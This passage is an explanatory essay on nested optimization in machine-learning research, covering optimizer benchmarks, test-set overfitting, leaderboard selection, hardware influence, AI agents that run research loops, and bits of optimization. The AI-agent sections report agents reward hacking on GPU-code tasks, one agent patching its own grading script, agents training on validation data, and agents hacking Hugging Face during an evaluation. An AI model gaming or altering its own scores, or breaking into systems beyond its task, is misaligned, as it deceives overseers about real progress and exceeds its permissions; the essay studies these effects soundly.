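No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The Soap paper had tuned its baseline separately, and its claimed speedup came closest to the measured one. The Sophia paper had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW unusually low. A comparison with a carefully tuned baseline can therefore still be misleading if something else in the experiment is wrong.

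Using the same settings for every optimizer would not be fair either. Weight decay worked best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing unfinished runs is as risky here as in automated search, because the loss curves of different optimizers can cross as the learning rate falls near the end of training.

Some of the progress was real. On smaller models, optimizers that treat each layer's weights as a matrix, including Muon and Soap, consistently beat those that treat every weight separately. But at 1.2 billion weights the advantage no longer showed up on benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%. Wen and colleagues predicted by extrapolation that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with a standard amount of data. However, they did not train a model of that size, and Moonshot chose a version of Muon for the much larger Kimi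 K2.

Careful comparisons can also disagree. Semenov and colleagues ran one at about the same time, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), and found that MARS and another optimizer, AdEMAMix, did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size. The runs that Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, which suit a handful of processors and favor optimizers that average out noise. Wen and colleagues had 128 processors and used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, where noise matters less, so the best method depended partly on the size of the laboratory's computer.

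### Overfitting a shared test set

The research loop can also overfit its outer objective. Gradient descent never uses the test set, but researchers see the test scores and use them to design their next model. Over many rounds, they may adapt to accidental features of the test examples, which is called adaptive overfitting.

Trying many models is not a serious problem by itself. If researchers fixed k models in advance and scored them on n random examples, then with 95% confidence every measured accuracy would be within

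√(ln(40k) / 2n)

of the true one. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and only 3.0 points for a million models.

The formula fails when the choice of a model depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on a competition leaderboard. The task is to predict secret yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, discards those that score below 50%, and combines the rest by majority vote on each answer. Every remaining list agrees with the secret labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

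Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels and the attacker submits 1,000 random lists. The lists the attacker keeps average about 50.6%, but their majority vote scores about 61%. The best single list would score less than 53%. On new examples, the combined answers would be right half the time, because the attacker has learned nothing about the task.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied the general problem of running a series of analyses on one dataset when each analysis depends on earlier results. One remedy is to limit what the results reveal, for example by adding a little noise. Blum and Hardt's Ladder method reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. Most submissions in the attack would then return no new information.

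The margin also limits how often the score can change. If it is one percentage point, a participant can improve at most about 100 times, however many entries they submit. In the worst case, the errors grow roughly as follows:

ordinary leaderboard: √(k/n)

Ladder: (log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions k appears only in a logarithm in the second formula, so even a very large number of submissions does little damage. Blum and Hardt also applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The ranking barely changed, so honest participants would have lost little.

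The Ladder requires an organizer who keeps the labels secret. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that on many research benchmarks, researchers have the whole test set and can check it as often as they like.

### Why the rankings mostly held

In theory, years of this should have made benchmark results unreliable. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using the same image sources and following the original procedures as closely as possible. It then tested models from about a decade of research on the new sets.

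Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models stayed almost the same, and the better models lost less. On CIFAR-10, the relationship was approximately

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

so two models one point apart on the old test set were about 1.7 points apart on the new one. On ImageNet, the corresponding figure was 1.1. If later models had owed their lead to overfitting, the gap between them and earlier models should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

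A loop that works by selection depends more on how models rank than on their accuracies. If a test set overstates every model's accuracy by ten points, the same model still ranks first.

Kaggle provided a broader test. It scores entries on a public part of the test set during a competition and on a private part afterwards. Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting, because public scores were often too high. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 competitions and found little overfitting. The top entries showed somewhat more, but the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had unusual test sets. One had only 90 public examples, and another came from the brain recordings of seven people.

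There are several possible explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are using something like the Ladder without knowing it. Mania and colleagues point out that models trained for the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand of them provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances to score well by luck (*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, 2019). Feldman and colleagues found that having many classes makes overfitting harder (*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, 2019), and ImageNet has a thousand classes.

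Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, directly measured how much a single search on the test set raises the reported score. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each search, they tried 30 random configurations and compared the one with the best validation score to the one with the best test score. On CIFAR-10, choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and in nearly half the searches both methods picked the same configuration. On a small paraphrase recognition task, the increase was 1.0 to 1.6 points. The ranking of model types hardly changed on any task.

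This is reassuring only if everyone tunes the same way. On the paraphrase task, the best model type scored 86.2% when tuned on validation data, and the runner-up scored 86.0%. If only the runner-up's developers had tuned on the test set, they would have reported 87.1% and taken first place. The experiment also used random search, which ignores earlier scores, unlike a human researcher. It did not measure what happens when a whole field reuses the same test set for years.

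Hardt warns that the stability of the ImageNet era may not carry over to language models. Those models train on large parts of the internet, and some may have trained on more material resembling the test than others, so a weaker model can outrank a stronger one. One remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

### Choosing among private variants

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, rates language models using visitors' votes instead of a fixed test set. Visitors enter their own questions, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. New questions arrive constantly, so models can't memorize the answers, but developers can still choose which models and scores to publish.

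*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Because every score contains some random error, the highest of several scores will on average be too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

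To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In their simulations, testing more versions privately led to a higher best rating, but their estimates of the gain are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

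Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is true, but a company that can choose between two noisy ratings will still publish the higher one. Arena also said that any developer could submit as many private versions as it had the capacity to test. Singh and colleagues work mainly at Cohere and several universities, and some of them had submitted models that compete on the leaderboard.

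Some of the benefit of private testing comes from real differences between versions, because testing can identify the one that people prefer. Arena's operators called this "a positive thing", The Decoder reported. The selection acts on finished weights, so the released model keeps whatever traits won the votes. Voters' preferences can also differ from other measures of quality. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Data from the outer loop can thus enter the inner loop directly, and companies with more models on Arena receive more of it.

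The tested model may also differ from the released one, as happened with Llama 4. Meta had entered an experimental version customized for human preference, and Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version to the leaderboard. Under a policy that Arena updated in April 2026, a developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and must make it public within two weeks. These rules help ensure that people can use the model behind a score, but they would not by themselves prevent a company from testing many versions and releasing the one with the luckiest rating.

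### Hardware and commercial demand

A method must also run well on the computers that researchers have. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network itself. Researchers had backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, by the 1960s and reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had used it to train networks for images. But most of the field did not accept deep networks as promising until decades later. Training them requires enormous numbers of matrix multiplications, which ordinary processors handled poorly because data had to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. Graphics processors, originally built for games and animation, could do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google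 used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Software had a similar influence. Until the mid-1990s, many AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules much better than neural networks. Anyone who wanted to test a network had to write more of the code themselves. Hugging Face's existing software was also a reason against using a mixture-of-experts design for SmolLM3.

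Hardware changes the outer score in the two-level problem. Researchers compare what methods achieve with a given amount of time and money. If a method runs ten times as slowly on current chips, they can run fewer experiments with it and must train smaller models. Others then see poor results and have less reason to try it. Hooker cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialized chips that most researchers use for neural networks.

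Chip design is a slow outer loop that responds to the methods already in use. Hooker says a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and makes economic sense only if the use it is designed for will last more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for methods with proven commercial uses, and the new chips make those methods even cheaper to run. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Chips optimized for them could discourage work on alternatives such as text diffusion, which might prove better in the long run.

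It is hard to establish how many good ideas the field has lost this way. Hooker acknowledges that nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware, and the best-documented cases are the ones that eventually succeeded. Still, neural networks succeeded after several decades of neglect, so such neglect is weak evidence against a method.

Commercial demand also influences the benchmarks. Hardt is persuaded by the argument that benchmarks serve industry's aims and give large companies a structural advantage. Technology executives have quoted their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders. A method that raises such a score has commercial value even if the improvement doesn't extend to other tasks.

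## AI agents that run the research loop

Language models can now do much of the proposing and testing that used to require human researchers. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor. When the task is to improve a training method, the agent chooses an experiment, runs it and uses the result to choose the next one. The agent runs this outer loop, while gradient descent still trains each network.

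### One cycle

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a small prototype that Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) describe in *AutoResearch-RL*, follows a simple cycle:

1. The agent reads the training script and the results so far.
2. It edits the script, for example by adding a layer or changing the optimizer.
3. The edited script trains a small language model for five minutes.
4. If the validation score beats the previous best, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it goes back to the earlier version.

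Every script gets five minutes, so a large model that takes few steps can be compared fairly with a small one that takes many. The time limit also brings back the short-horizon problem, because the loop favors whatever learns most in that time.

Random search and Bayesian optimization can only choose from ranges that someone specified. If training is slow because of badly chosen attention code, changing the learning rate won't fix it, but an agent can rewrite the code. An agent can also learn more from a failed trial. A Bayesian optimizer might record only that a setting exceeded the memory limit, whereas an agent can read how far the run exceeded it and look for ways to use less memory.

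In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe such a loop as "stochastic black-box hill climbing", because the agent sees noisy scores and has no gradient to follow. The model's knowledge of published research makes the loop better than blind trial and error by concentrating its proposals on changes that are likely to work. In random search, 59 draws will probably include one of the best 5% of settings, but this result does not apply to the agent because its proposals are not independent draws from a fixed range.

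### From faster code to whole training recipes

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, Gemini models proposed changes to programs, an automatic evaluator scored the results, and high-scoring programs became the starting point for more changes. In an early case of models speeding up the training of their own model family, AlphaEvolve improved part of the software that trains Gemini models.

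AlphaEvolve worked on algorithms and infrastructure. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents edit whole training programs. Each agent specialized in one part of the recipe, such as the architecture, the data or the optimizer, and all of them read a shared record of earlier proposals, code changes, scores and failures. People did not choose, correct or repair any trials after the run started.

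| Task | What counts as better | Trials | Start | Best | Trials that set a new best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Lower prediction error, with at most 16 MB of code and weights and ten minutes of training on eight GPUs | 900 | 1.0810 bits per byte | 1.0722 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | Higher score on a set of language tests after training within a fixed time | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 5 |
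| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Less training time to reach 96% accuracy | 97 | 26.36 seconds | 25.15 seconds | 4 |

Only 45 of the 1,197 trials improved on the best recipe so far. Another 592 ran properly without improving on it, and the remaining 560 crashed or broke one of the task's rules.

By a strict count, 157 trials changed the architecture and so went beyond tuning. Others rewrote loss functions or optimizer code. The most useful rewrite was in NanoChat, where an agent found that the attention design forced some layers to use slow code. It changed the design so that all 12 layers could use a faster routine, and later agents used the saved time to train on more data. The score had reached 0.2241 by trial 25, and the remaining 175 trials added only 0.0003. The 38.7% gain on this task therefore came mostly from training on more data within the time limit, not from a better way of learning from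 each example. On CIFAR-10, part of the speedup came from skipping accuracy checks used only for logging.

Ning and colleagues say that their agents combined and adapted known techniques and invented nothing as new as the original Transformer.

The shared record seems to have helped a great deal. In 200 trials on Parameter Golf, agents with the record found 16 improvements and reduced the error by 0.0079, while agents without it found three and reduced the error by 0.0036. Agents without the record also exceeded the evaluation time limit in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19% for agents with it, because they kept repeating a mistake they could have seen in the record. Ten agents with identical instructions did slightly worse than ten specialists. However, each setup was run only once, and identical agents can get very different results on the same task.

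In a larger task, Zhou and colleagues gave four copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and had them turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a model trained only to predict text, into a general assistant. In 104 hours and for about $12,000, the agents raised the model's average score on six development tests from 15.9 to 67.3. On a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about, its average rose from 9.2 to 48.2. Alibaba's own assistant version of the model scored about the same, with 66.5 and 47.9.

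The agents in this loop passed on weights as well as methods, because they could start from each other's models or merge them. Every new best model after hour 21 combined training by several agents. Like population-based training, the loop could therefore preserve traits that no written recipe describes.

### AIDE²: an agent that rewrites a research agent

In these studies, the training recipe improves but the agents' way of doing research stays the same. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a level above that with AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent's harness. The harness is the software around a language model that controls what the model reads, which solution it works on next and how it checks results. The language models' weights never change.

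| Level | What varies | What it scores | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training, in tasks that include it | A network's weights | Training loss | The trained network |
| Inner agent | The code of a solution | The task's public score | One chosen solution per task |
| Outer agent | The inner agent's code | The average private score over all tasks | The best inner agent so far |

The tasks were to train models, to devise algorithms for programming-contest puzzles and to improve the harnesses of other agents. On each task, the inner agent edits a program, sees its public score and edits again until it has spent a fixed budget. It then submits one solution x̂ₜ, which the system scores on data the inner agent has never seen. The inner agent's grade is the average of these private scores over T tasks:

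g(a) = (1/T) Σₜ private score of x̂ₜ

The outer agent reads the grades of earlier versions and proposes a rewrite, which the system keeps if it gets the highest grade so far. Since the budget is fixed, an agent can't raise its grade just by using more resources.

Keeping the public and private scores separate penalizes overfitting. Suppose one inner agent produces a classifier with 95% accuracy on the public data and 85% on the private data, while another gets 92% and 90%. The first does better on the data the agents can see, but the outer loop selects the second because it does better on the private data. The public score serves the same purpose as training loss, and the private score the same purpose as validation loss.

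The private score is hidden only from the inner agent, though. The outer agent sees a grade after every working proposal, so over a long run it can overfit the private data, just as researchers can overfit a shared test set. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the results on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The starting agent was a deliberately simplified version of an older one. Staff at Weco AI, the company behind the project, had spent two years developing a production agent that scored 0.749, so about 60% of the gain went to matching the human-designed agent. In two more complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

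The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four outside benchmarks. Three of these resembled the tasks used for selection, but the fourth, improving the core of a physics-based weather model, did not. On that task, the final agent and an earlier version from the same run found the same kind of improvement in all three attempts, while the production agent and the starting agent each found a comparable improvement at most once. The earlier version also did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so a higher grade did not always mean better results on outside benchmarks.

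The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and reread its entire history at every step. Among other changes, the final agent spreads its effort over five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and reads short summaries instead of the full history. On two of the benchmarks, its prompts were about a fiftieth as long as the starting agent's, which left more of the budget for experiments.

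The rewrites also reduced reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small pieces of GPU code, then checked whether the speedup survived when the code ran inside real training programs. Of 38 cases, 55% counted as reward hacking for the starting agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the production agent. The last two differ by only three cases. The private scores may have favored honest solutions, and the final agent's prompts contain a reminder that hidden data will decide the score. The experiment doesn't identify which change caused the reduction.

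One accepted change affected the scoring itself. A task's private scoring script crashed whenever any test case failed, and the final agent included a patch to prevent the crash. The patch fixed a real fault, but it also shows that a candidate could change how its own grading ran.

In the main run of AIDE², each accepted agent became the one that the next round edited, but the production agent did all the editing. Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on whether the agent doing the editing must also improve. To test whether a better research agent is also better at improving research agents, Srikanth and colleagues put one of the discovered agents in the outer role for three runs and compared it with the production agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The discovered agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent,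 but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion. The results therefore show that the loop improves research agents, but not yet that it speeds up as it goes.

### Settling on one family of ideas

An agent that can write any program may still try only a few kinds. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on the same programming task. Final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and the weaker runs didn't catch up even with much more computing. Cai and colleagues mapped the programs by how similarly they worked and found that each run mostly stayed in one region, which they call an idea basin.

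Their remedy starts with four agents and keeps the one with the best score. After one-third of the budget, and again after two-thirds, it copies that agent's files to four agents with empty chat histories and continues with the best of them. The new agents can thus build on the earlier progress without being tied to the old line of reasoning. This resembles population-based training, except that the copies contain programs and notes.

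On 13 tasks, with scores rescaled for comparison, this method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs. Roughly half the computing went into branches that the method then dropped, so a single run must have wasted much of its budget. Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on 11 of the tasks. Clearing the history alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, copying alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

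Most of these tasks were puzzles or engineering problems. On the neural network design task, the method averaged 0.572, compared with 0.560 for the best of four runs, a small difference given how much the results varied. But Zhou and colleagues saw the same narrowing in a real training project. Within an hour, all four of their agents were building on the same public collection of worked reasoning examples, and they later dropped the few alternatives they tried because these scored lower. Four copies of one model were trained on the same literature, so running them in parallel adds less variety than hiring four researchers would. The outer agent in AIDE² had independently found a partial remedy, which is to continue from the best solution with a different strategy every five steps.

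### Misreading the score and interfering with it

You can't tell from a whole program's score which of its changes helped. If two changes together raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, one may have added five points and the other removed one. In *DAGLoop*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the agent plan comparisons that isolate each change. When the second change depends on the first, its effect is measured by comparing the program with both changes to the program with only the first. On 36 tasks, their system averaged 0.646, compared with 0.583 for an ordinary agent using the same language model.

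Random variation can also look like improvement, as it does on leaderboards. If retraining the same recipe shifts its accuracy by about 0.2 points, the best of 100 useless edits will score about half a point above average, and the loop will keep it. In AIDE², such an edit would become the basis for all later rewrites.

On *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experiment design, models did worse than human experts. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

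Agents can also cheat. The most common violation among the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn threw out was training on the validation data. They found no cheating in the final submissions of the current leading models, but credit this partly to prompts and tasks designed to discourage it. Zhou and colleagues' project used another safeguard, hidden tests. Their agents checked the format, length and difficulty of their training data but seldom whether the answers were correct, a fault that can easily go unnoticed when the benchmark score is good. More serious interference has occurred outside these studies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

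### Cheaper experiments or better discoveries

AI agents could speed up research iteration, the field's outermost loop. TasteVal measures one part of that loop, the choice of experiments. A model or a human expert proposes each experiment and interprets the result, while the same coding agent does the programming for both. The eight machine-learning tasks each have a limit of 40 hours on one GPU. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the models are compared with the best expert attempt.

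The main measure is how much compute the expert and the model each use to reach the same score. If the expert uses 40 GPU-hours and the model uses 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without a similar acceleration. These findings are compatible because progress usually slows late in a run, so a model can reach the expert's final score in half the time and still finish only slightly ahead. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence of agents making experiments more efficient than of agents making better discoveries.

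None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The same was true of the human submissions, of which 72% combined known parts, 20% followed existing recipes and 8% modified a known part. Forty GPU-hours may be too little compute to invent one, so these results don't show whether models are less inventive than people.

Real research also lacks TasteVal's clear, fast scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though that was too few tasks for statistical significance. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of research problem, which is harder to score. Anthropic built a separate benchmark of 92 choices between AI safety proposals and estimates that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time.

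### Is AI development speeding up?

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant and did not leave whole projects to it.

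Measures of individual productivity gave much higher figures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. Assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree.

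AI can speed up some research tasks greatly while speeding up the whole process much less. Writing code faster, for example, doesn't shorten a long training run. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, which is a speedup of only about 1.85 times.

The twofold estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check and may overstate wider progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In his full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is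 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

A single new method can also accelerate capabilities, without any change in who does the research. Epoch AI, a research group, found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, apparently caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a one-time jump could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models, but not those of its unreleased ones. METR's estimate included the unreleased models, whose scores are harder for outsiders to check.

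By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of its AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating some components with people still involved. Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. However, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published in late November. The interview is more recent, but a remark by an executive is weaker evidence than a measured trend. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also really differ, since they use different models, tools and capability indexes.

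## How to measure the optimization done at each level

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research differ partly because they measure different things, such as lines of code or progress on benchmarks. Comparing gradient descent, tuning and research is even harder, because each level changes different things and has its own score. One proposal is to use bits to measure what each level achieves.

### Bits of optimization

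Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target a process hits. One ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and finds the share that are at least as good as the outcome the process achieved. Then

bits = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

If the result is the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes, the share of outcomes at least as good is 2/8, which gives 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share. If some outcomes are likelier than others, the share becomes the probability of doing at least as well by default, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explains.

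For a tuning search, the default is a random draw from the chosen range of settings, and validation score determines the ranking. After 1,000 random runs, about one new run in 1,000 would match the best so far. The best run therefore represents log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, of optimization. Doubling the number of runs adds one more bit.

If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.23 accuracy points in the DARTS architecture space, so the best of 1,000 architectures there would score about 0.75 points above the mean.

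Some of that gain is luck. If half the variance in scores comes from real differences between runs and half from noise, a run with a very high score is usually both good and lucky, and on average only half of its lead is real. The winner's true lead is then about 1.6 standard deviations of the measured scores. The standard deviation of true quality is smaller by a factor of √2, so the same lead is about 2.3 standard deviations of true quality.

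| Random runs | Bits | Best measured score, in standard deviations above the mean | True quality of that run, in standard deviations of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

About one random run in 90 has a true quality at least 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Measured by true quality, the search achieved about 6.5 bits of optimization, not 10. In the architecture example, the real gain would be about 0.37 points.

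Whether luck counts as noise depends on what the loop passes on. If a run did well because of lucky starting weights, a search that keeps only the settings loses that advantage when it retrains, while population-based training keeps it by copying the weights. Luck in which examples ended up in the validation set doesn't help either method on new data.

### Objections to counting bits

The number of bits depends on the baseline. Suppose 5% of the learning rates in a range work well, so finding one takes 4.3 bits. Making the range ten times as large by adding useless values raises this to 7.6 bits, so the search looks more powerful although its result is no better. Conversely, a researcher who removes bad options in advance leaves fewer bits for the automated search, as happened with architecture search.

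In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argues that finding the right baseline is essentially the whole problem. Another objects that an algorithm's results would never surprise someone who knew exactly how it worked, so nothing would count as optimization. The reply is that the baseline should describe what one would expect without an optimizer. Such a baseline is easy to specify for a tuning search but not for research, because nobody knows which methods machine learning would use if researchers had chosen them at random.

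The number of bits also depends on how outcomes are ranked. Any sequence of 30 coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimization if we decide afterwards that it was the goal. Yudkowsky responds that we are justified in attributing a goal to a process only if doing so shortens the full description of events, including the description of the goal. An outer loop with a written score passes this test more easily than a research field does. But two loops with written scores may still rank results differently. The run with the lowest training loss might be only average on validation data, so it would have many bits when ranked by training loss and one bit when ranked by validation performance.

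Bits also don't measure how much computation a search uses. In the discussion of Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a commenter objects that exhaustive search would get the highest possible score, since it always finds the best outcome eventually. Armstrong replies that time counts indirectly, because a system that runs out of it achieves nothing. This works for a particular program on a particular computer with a deadline, but it doesn't give an algorithm a score that is independent of the computer and the deadline.

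Another commenter compares two problems. One is to find the number to add to x to get z, which takes a single subtraction. The other is to find values that make a complicated logical formula true, for which no fast general method is known. If the problems are sized so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, both solutions represent the same number of bits of optimization, although the second takes far more work to find.

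Finally, bits don't show how much better the outcome is. Armstrong imagines an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Some commenters attribute this to the problem being solved rather than to a fault in the measure. If solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

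*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that takes the size of improvements into account. One candidate compares every outcome with the worst one, but the result depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. With another, doubling the numbers assigned to the outcomes' value also doubles the measured amount of optimization. The post ends without a satisfactory definition.

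### Why a gradient step is not a random trial

Counting each gradient step as a random trial greatly underestimates the optimization done by gradient descent. SmolLM3's main run took about 4.7 million steps, which would count as log₂(4.7 million), or about 22 bits. Picking the best of 4.7 million random networks would also count as 22 bits, but nobody would expect that network to write a coherent sentence.

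Random trials are independent, whereas each gradient step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A gradient also shows how to change every weight at once. Suppose each of a model's 100 weights has a correct sign, and each wrong sign adds separately to the loss. Guessing all 100 signs at random would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Flipping one sign at a time and keeping the improvements would take at most 100 trials. With a suitable loss, a single gradient step could correct every sign, which would be 100 bits of optimization. In a real network, the best value of one weight depends on the others, and the gradient is reliable only for small changes, so training needs many steps.

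Researchers have compared gradient descent with guess and check, which draws complete sets of weights from a fixed distribution until one has a low enough training loss (*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, 2025). Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out that a random function fits n yes-or-no labels with probability 1/2ⁿ. Fitting 32 labels by chance would therefore take about 4 billion draws, or 32 bits of optimization. Random networks are not quite random functions, but Peleg and Hein's experiments still stopped at about 32 examples.

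For language models, the numbers are much larger. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random initialization would produce a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a model with about 31 million weights. The chance is about one in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits.

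This is probably far more than the number of bits in Yudkowsky's sense. The estimate covers only networks close to the trained one that make nearly the same predictions, while his measure would also count every other network that predicts text equally well. The method also tends to underestimate the probability. The true figure could be much lower than 1.2 billion and still be far above 22.

Bits of optimization from different levels can't simply be compared. Choosing the best of 1,000 networks is about 10 bits of optimization whether or not the networks have been trained. If they have, the choice might produce a noticeably better model, but the best of 1,000 untrained networks would still be almost useless.

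### Learning and evolution on the same problem

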